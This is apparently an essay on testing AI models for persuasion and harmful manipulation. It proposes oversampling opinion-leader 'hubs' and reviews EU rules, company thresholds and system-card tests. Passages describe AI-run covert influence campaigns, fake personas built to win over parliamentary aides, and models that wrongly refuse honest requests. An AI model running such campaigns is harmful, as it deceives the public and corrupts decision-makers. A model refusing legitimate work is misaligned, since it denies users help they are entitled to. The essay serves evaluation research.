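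Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose one commentator in 200 would hold a long conversation with a stranger, one in ten of those would change sides, and one in five of the converts would post about it. Each attempt would then have a one in 10,000 chance of success. A model twice as good at changing minds would raise that to one in 5,000. If instead one commentator in 20 were willing to talk, the original model's chance would be one in 1,000.

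## How persuasive capability is evaluated, and how network position could be included

Persuasive capability is how much a model can change people's beliefs or actions compared with a stated alternative, such as a human persuader. AI companies test it before releasing some models, through either experiments on people or much simpler exercises between two models. They largely decide for themselves whom to test, what to compare the model with and what result would worry them, though European rules now set some limits.

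### The EU's definition of harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

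The chapter lists four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The methods include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The definition specifically mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

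A company that measures only a model's effect on the average adult therefore covers half of this definition. A finance minister clearly counts as a high-stakes decision-maker. A podcaster with two million listeners probably doesn't, and matters under the definition mainly as a way to reach a large population. A trusted neighbourhood technician fits neither description. But companies following the code are also supposed to work out how a model could cause harm, so they could already include pathways that run through commentators or journalists.

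The code is more specific about test methods than about who should take part. Results must hold outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. Testers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could, which may mean training it further or giving it tools. Companies must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already judged acceptable or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. None of these requirements concerns the participants' audience or expertise.

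The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the code's references to manipulation and democratic processes, but considered them too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Commission's AI Office met signatories two weeks before that date to discuss how information about real-world use could supplement tests done before release. Such information could show how often users try to approach journalists or politicians, which tests on volunteers cannot show.

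### Google DeepMind's threshold and tests

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. The company measures that harm against a world without generative AI. It calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

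The April 2026 version of the framework added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. They cover risks from biological and other weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not from manipulation. A model that could win over a handful of commentators might therefore stay below Google DeepMind's only manipulation threshold. For models that reach this threshold, the company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. That reasoning is weaker when a hub repeats a false claim the night before an election.

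Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a persuasion test with 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the flashcards on most measures, but did not significantly outperform the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro or come near the level that would trigger a closer review. Google has released many models since, including a Gemini 4 model listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* by October 2026.

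*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method, used in nine studies of 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. They then either exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one side or read one-sided cards, and rated their view again. Afterwards they could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus of about $3 to support a cause.

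The researchers told one version of the chatbot to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. They gave another version the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. On public policy, 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent of the second's, yet the two were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind. A test that only counts manipulative sentences would therefore be a poor measure of whether a model succeeds in persuading people.

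Results also varied by country and by subject, with the chatbot doing best on investments and worst on health. Of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. If nationality matters this much, there is little reason to assume that a newspaper editor would react like a crowd worker.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that they studied one-to-one conversations, which only partly addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies. They also left out the use of models to write campaign material, so their study excludes most of the operations in Anthropic's and OpenAI's threat reports.

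### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion along with risks such as cyberattacks. The company removed persuasion in April 2025, when it revised the framework to track only risks of severe harm that would be sudden or impossible to repair. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

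Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes, told Fortune magazine that the change looked like a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. In later experiments, leading models out-persuaded champion debaters, which supports his concern about capability.

OpenAI's investigations uncovered the Russian front in Latin America and Iran's invented journalists, and they show how operators use a model, which a laboratory test cannot do. But an investigation can start only after people have begun to misuse a model. If a company tests a new model before release and finds it much more persuasive, it can still delay the release or add safeguards. Early warning is even more valuable for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it after release.

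### What recent system cards measure

Companies publish safety results in documents called system cards or model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a test of whether the model can run an influence campaign by itself. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the test gives a model the tools of a simulated social media platform, including moderators and users who push back. In one scenario, the model runs a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses a version of the model with reduced safety training so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

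Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them and the targets were simulated. The test is still closer to real operations than a single conversation is, since the model has to find an audience as well as write for it.

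xAI takes a much simpler approach. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI designed, in which one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns without saying it first. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against an older and smaller Grok model, down from 13 per cent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, because it did badly at such a simple task. But coaxing a word out of a chatbot is unlike changing a person's opinion, and even the Grok model that Chen, Kalla and Le tested on real people was more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

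Other tests measure whether a model agrees to persuade at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This result reflects Gemini's safeguards and doesn't show whether it is more or less persuasive than the models that refused. Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 5 responds to election-related misuse over several turns and found fewer failed or borderline responses than from Opus 4.8.

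### Operations that don't need to go viral

System cards describe what a model might do, so analysts need a separate measure of what an operation achieved. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the usual measure, Nimmo's Breakout Scale, is inadequate for operations that can succeed without wide exposure.

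Its main example is a commercial service that Anthropic disclosed in April 2025. It used Claude to run fake personas that promoted political views for clients. The personas built relationships and joined communities instead of trying to go viral. Anthropic called for new ways to evaluate such operations.

The difference matters a great deal for opinion leaders. Suppose an operation spends a year befriending 12 parliamentary aides in private messages, and three of them change the advice they give. Nothing appears in the media and no celebrity reposts anything, so the operation would get one of the lowest ratings. An operation that copies a meme to several communities on three platforms would be rated higher, in Category Three, even if almost nobody read the meme.

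The ICML paper proposes a framework that covers three things the scale omits: conversations between individual people and an AI, how far an operation has become part of a community, and information held inside AI models. The third would include attempts to plant claims that chatbots later repeat. The framework is meant both to measure impact and to help analysts judge how much AI added to an operation.

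Private relationships leave much less public evidence than viral posts do. Analysts would usually need messages obtained from the AI company, the platform or the target to know a relationship existed, and even then a friendly exchange does not show that the persona changed anyone's advice. Analysts could keep the Breakout Scale for public spread and report separately how many people an operation approached, how many replied, how long contact lasted, and what position those people held.

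### How an average can rank two models wrongly

Tests before release have a similar blind spot, because they give every participant equal weight. Imagine a population of 990 ordinary people and 10 hubs. Model A persuades 6 per cent of the ordinary people and none of the hubs. Model B persuades 4 per cent of the ordinary people and 10 per cent of the hubs. (These numbers are invented.)

Model A persuades about 59 people, all of them ordinary. Model B persuades about 40 ordinary people and one hub. A test that reports the average would score model A at 5.9 per cent and model B at 4.1 per cent, and most readers would conclude that A is more dangerous.

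The picture changes if persuaded hubs bring others with them. Let p be the share of ordinary people whom a model persuades, h the share of hubs, and m the number of others whom each persuaded hub brings over. Then

**people persuaded = 990 × p + 10 × h × (1 + m)**

| Others whom each persuaded hub brings over | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 59.4 | 50.6 |
| 19 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
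| 50 | 59.4 | 90.6 |

The ranking reverses when a hub brings over about 19 people, which is not many for a hub. The average celebrity in the Indonesian vaccination campaign would need to convince roughly one follower in 5,000 to bring over 50 people.

Two complications favour model A. First, persuaded hubs may keep their new opinion to themselves. If only one in five repeats it, each one who does must bring over about 94 people before B overtakes A. Second, ordinary people also talk to their friends. If every two persuaded ordinary people bring over one more between them, the number of people each persuaded hub must bring over before B overtakes A rises from about 19 to 29.

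Model B's result is also much less certain. With ten hubs and a 10 per cent chance of persuading each, there is a 35 per cent chance that it persuades none, in which case model A persuades more people. But an operator with access to both models could use A on ordinary people and B on hubs, which would persuade about 110 people if each persuaded hub brings over 50 others. A company or regulator should therefore look at the success rates for ordinary people and hubs separately, because a model can add to the danger even when its overall score is lower than an existing model's.

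### How many hubs a test needs

Ten hubs are far too few to measure h. If a model persuades none of the ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail with all ten about one time in twenty. Model B would look exactly like model A in more than a third of such tests.

Testers would need around 80 hubs per model to have about an 80 per cent chance of telling a rate of zero from one of 10 per cent, and more than 400 to tell 5 per cent from 10 per cent. A random sample would need 8,000 people per model to include 80 hubs if one person in a hundred is a hub, and 800,000 if one in 10,000 is.

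Testers can avoid this by oversampling hubs, which means recruiting far more of them than their share of the population. They would then have to report the groups separately or weight the results. If half of the participants were hubs, model B's raw average would be 7 per cent, which does not describe any real population. Weighting hubs at their true share of 1 per cent brings the average back to 4.1 per cent. Multiplying each group's result by the number of people it influences gives an estimate of the wider effect.

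### What a fuller test would include

Follower counts alone would be a poor way to choose the participants, because many opinion leaders have small audiences. Expertise matters as well, since someone who knows a subject can spot a false claim. For a test about vaccines, the participants might look like this:

| | Knows the subject well | Knows little about it |
|---|---|---|
| **Large audience** | A health correspondent | A football commentator |
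| **Small audience, but others rely on their judgement** | A village pharmacist | A popular youth-club leader |
| **Small audience, and few ask their opinion** | A retired laboratory technician | A randomly chosen adult |

If the model persuades football commentators but not health correspondents, the correspondents' expertise probably explains their resistance. If it persuades neither group, the cause may be something hubs share, such as a public reputation to protect.

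The next step is to measure how often persuaded people repeat the message and how it affects those who hear it. One way is to randomly assign participants to a conversation with the model or a control conversation, then let each choose whether to write a note about the subject to a second participant. The testers would survey all the second participants, including those who never got a note. Suppose 30 of 100 people in the model's group and 10 of 100 in the control group write notes, and each note moves its reader by 4 points. Second participants then move by an average of 1.2 points in the model's group and 0.4 in the control group, so the model's effect on them is 0.8 points. Comparing only people who received notes would show no difference, because it would miss the model's effect on how many people write.

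The reader should know the writer, because a familiar name mattered in the Indonesian trial and a note from a stranger would lose that effect. Ordinary participants could each enrol a friend, and a commentator could invite willing followers.

Tests should involve contact over more than one sitting. Both the EU's definition and Google DeepMind's threshold refer to repeated exchanges with a model, but participants in the Google DeepMind studies could finish after five rounds. The eight-week trial with American voters showed that researchers can follow people over a longer period. Testers studying hubs would want to know which of them answer a second and third message, and whether a changed opinion lasts long enough for them to publish something.

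The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose 30 per cent of people change sides after talking to a chatbot. If flashcards change 20 per cent, the odds of changing sides are 1.7 times as high with the chatbot. If better flashcards change 28 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.1, even though the chatbot is as persuasive as before. Something similar may have happened in the health studies by Akbulut and colleagues, where the flashcards were made to look like reviews from focus groups and worked unusually well.

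Without AI, an operator would realistically hire a writer or canvasser to persuade ordinary people, and someone who pitches stories or lobbies for a living to persuade hubs, rather than use flashcards. Testers should give these people the same information as the model and a comparable budget. If a press officer and the model each persuade 10 per cent of journalists, the model's advantage is its lower cost and the number of people it can contact.

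Finally, testers should check whether the released version of a model would help with a covert campaign. They should score this separately from persuasiveness, because a very persuasive model that reliably refuses such requests poses a different risk from a less persuasive one that complies with every request. The test requests should span a whole project, since an operator can split the work into many innocent-looking tasks. Testers should pair them with honest requests, such as a charity writing to journalists under its own name. A model that refuses both is failing to separate deceptive requests from honest ones, and will frustrate many legitimate users. The score is less informative for downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards.

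### Consent and cost

Persuasion tests often rely on misleading participants, at least for a while. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, investment funds and supplements in their studies, and explained this to participants afterwards with a video and a compulsory quiz. An ethics committee that included independent academics oversaw the work. According to King's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind is still working out how to test ethically where the stakes are higher, such as in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

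Hubs make this harder because a commentator who leaves with a false belief could repeat it to a million people before the debriefing, while an ordinary participant might tell a few friends. Invented subjects reduce the danger but also remove much of what makes hubs different, since nobody has taken a public position on an invented supplement. A reasonable compromise would be to use accurate arguments about real but minor subjects, such as whether a city should change its bus routes. Participants could agree not to publish anything about the subject until the debriefing, but the testers would then have to measure sharing inside the study, where people may share more freely than they would in public.

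The people who receive a passed-on message need to consent too, which is another reason to enrol friends and followers in advance. Because prominent people are easy to identify, testers should publish results only for groups. A table showing which kinds of journalist were persuaded by which arguments would also be useful to someone running a persuasion campaign.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle than finding enough willing hubs. Suppose it costs $500 to recruit a hub and $10 to recruit an ordinary participant. Testing two models on 80 hubs each would cost $80,000, and adding 800 ordinary people per model would cost $16,000 more. But if six companies each tested four models a year on new participants, they would need 1,920 hubs a year. The EU code suggests that evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most tests, which is little time to persuade 80 journalists and creators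 to take part.

A standing panel, shared between companies and run by an independent body, would help with both problems. The code's signatories already recognise the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Panel members would gradually get better at noticing an AI's style, so the organisers would have to replace some of them regularly. Companies could also save money by testing models on hubs only once a year. Testing on hubs only when a model's score with ordinary people rises would miss model B, which scores lower with ordinary people than model A.

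### Simulated participants

Language models that play journalists and politicians would avoid most of these difficulties. They need no debriefing and can talk to a new model within an hour of its completion. But nobody yet knows whether a simulated editor is persuaded by the same arguments as a real one, which is partly why Anthropic could not draw a conclusion from its own test.

Simulated people can change how the persuader behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the chatbot used manipulative tactics more often, probably because the simulated users wrote differently from the human ones. A company that relied on simulated dialogues would have overestimated how often its model manipulates people.

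Testers could check the simulation by running the same test on 80 real hubs and 80 simulated ones. The simulated hubs should rank the models in the same order as the real ones and respond similarly to changes in length or tone, though they would not have to match every reaction. Testers would have to repeat the check for new models, since a simulation that works for one model may fail for a more persuasive one.

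Simulations are more useful for studying the network than for studying the people in it. Olejnik and colleagues built a framework in which researchers can change who follows whom and which posts the platform displays while keeping the campaign the same. They have run it with up to 100,000 agents, and it records each step from a post to the person who saw it and any change in that person's attitude. Researchers could enter persuasion and sharing rates from experiments with real people into such a simulation and see how much the result depends on whether the persuaded person is a hub.

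### The objection that distribution is the real problem

Many influence operations fail because nobody sees their posts, and neither Tenet Media's backers nor Operation Overload relied on persuasive writing. If operators mainly lack distribution, testing whether a model can set up accounts, get past moderators and find readers would be more informative than an expensive test of how well it persuades hubs, since that skill would seldom decide the outcome.

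The objection is strong for ordinary targets but weaker for hubs, because a persuaded hub spreads the message to its own audience. Good writing probably helped Iran's invented journalists place articles in small outlets, which gave the operation readers it could not have reached alone.

Still, if testers pay hubs to sit through a conversation, they don't learn whether a persuader could get the hubs' attention. They could measure that first, fairly cheaply. Panel members would agree in advance to receive some unannounced messages over several months, each written by a model or a professional, and testers would count how many they answered. If they answered almost none, testing longer conversations with hubs would add little, and the money would be better spent on finding undisclosed payments and fake news outlets. If the model's messages drew clearly more replies than the professional's, the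 full test would be worth running.
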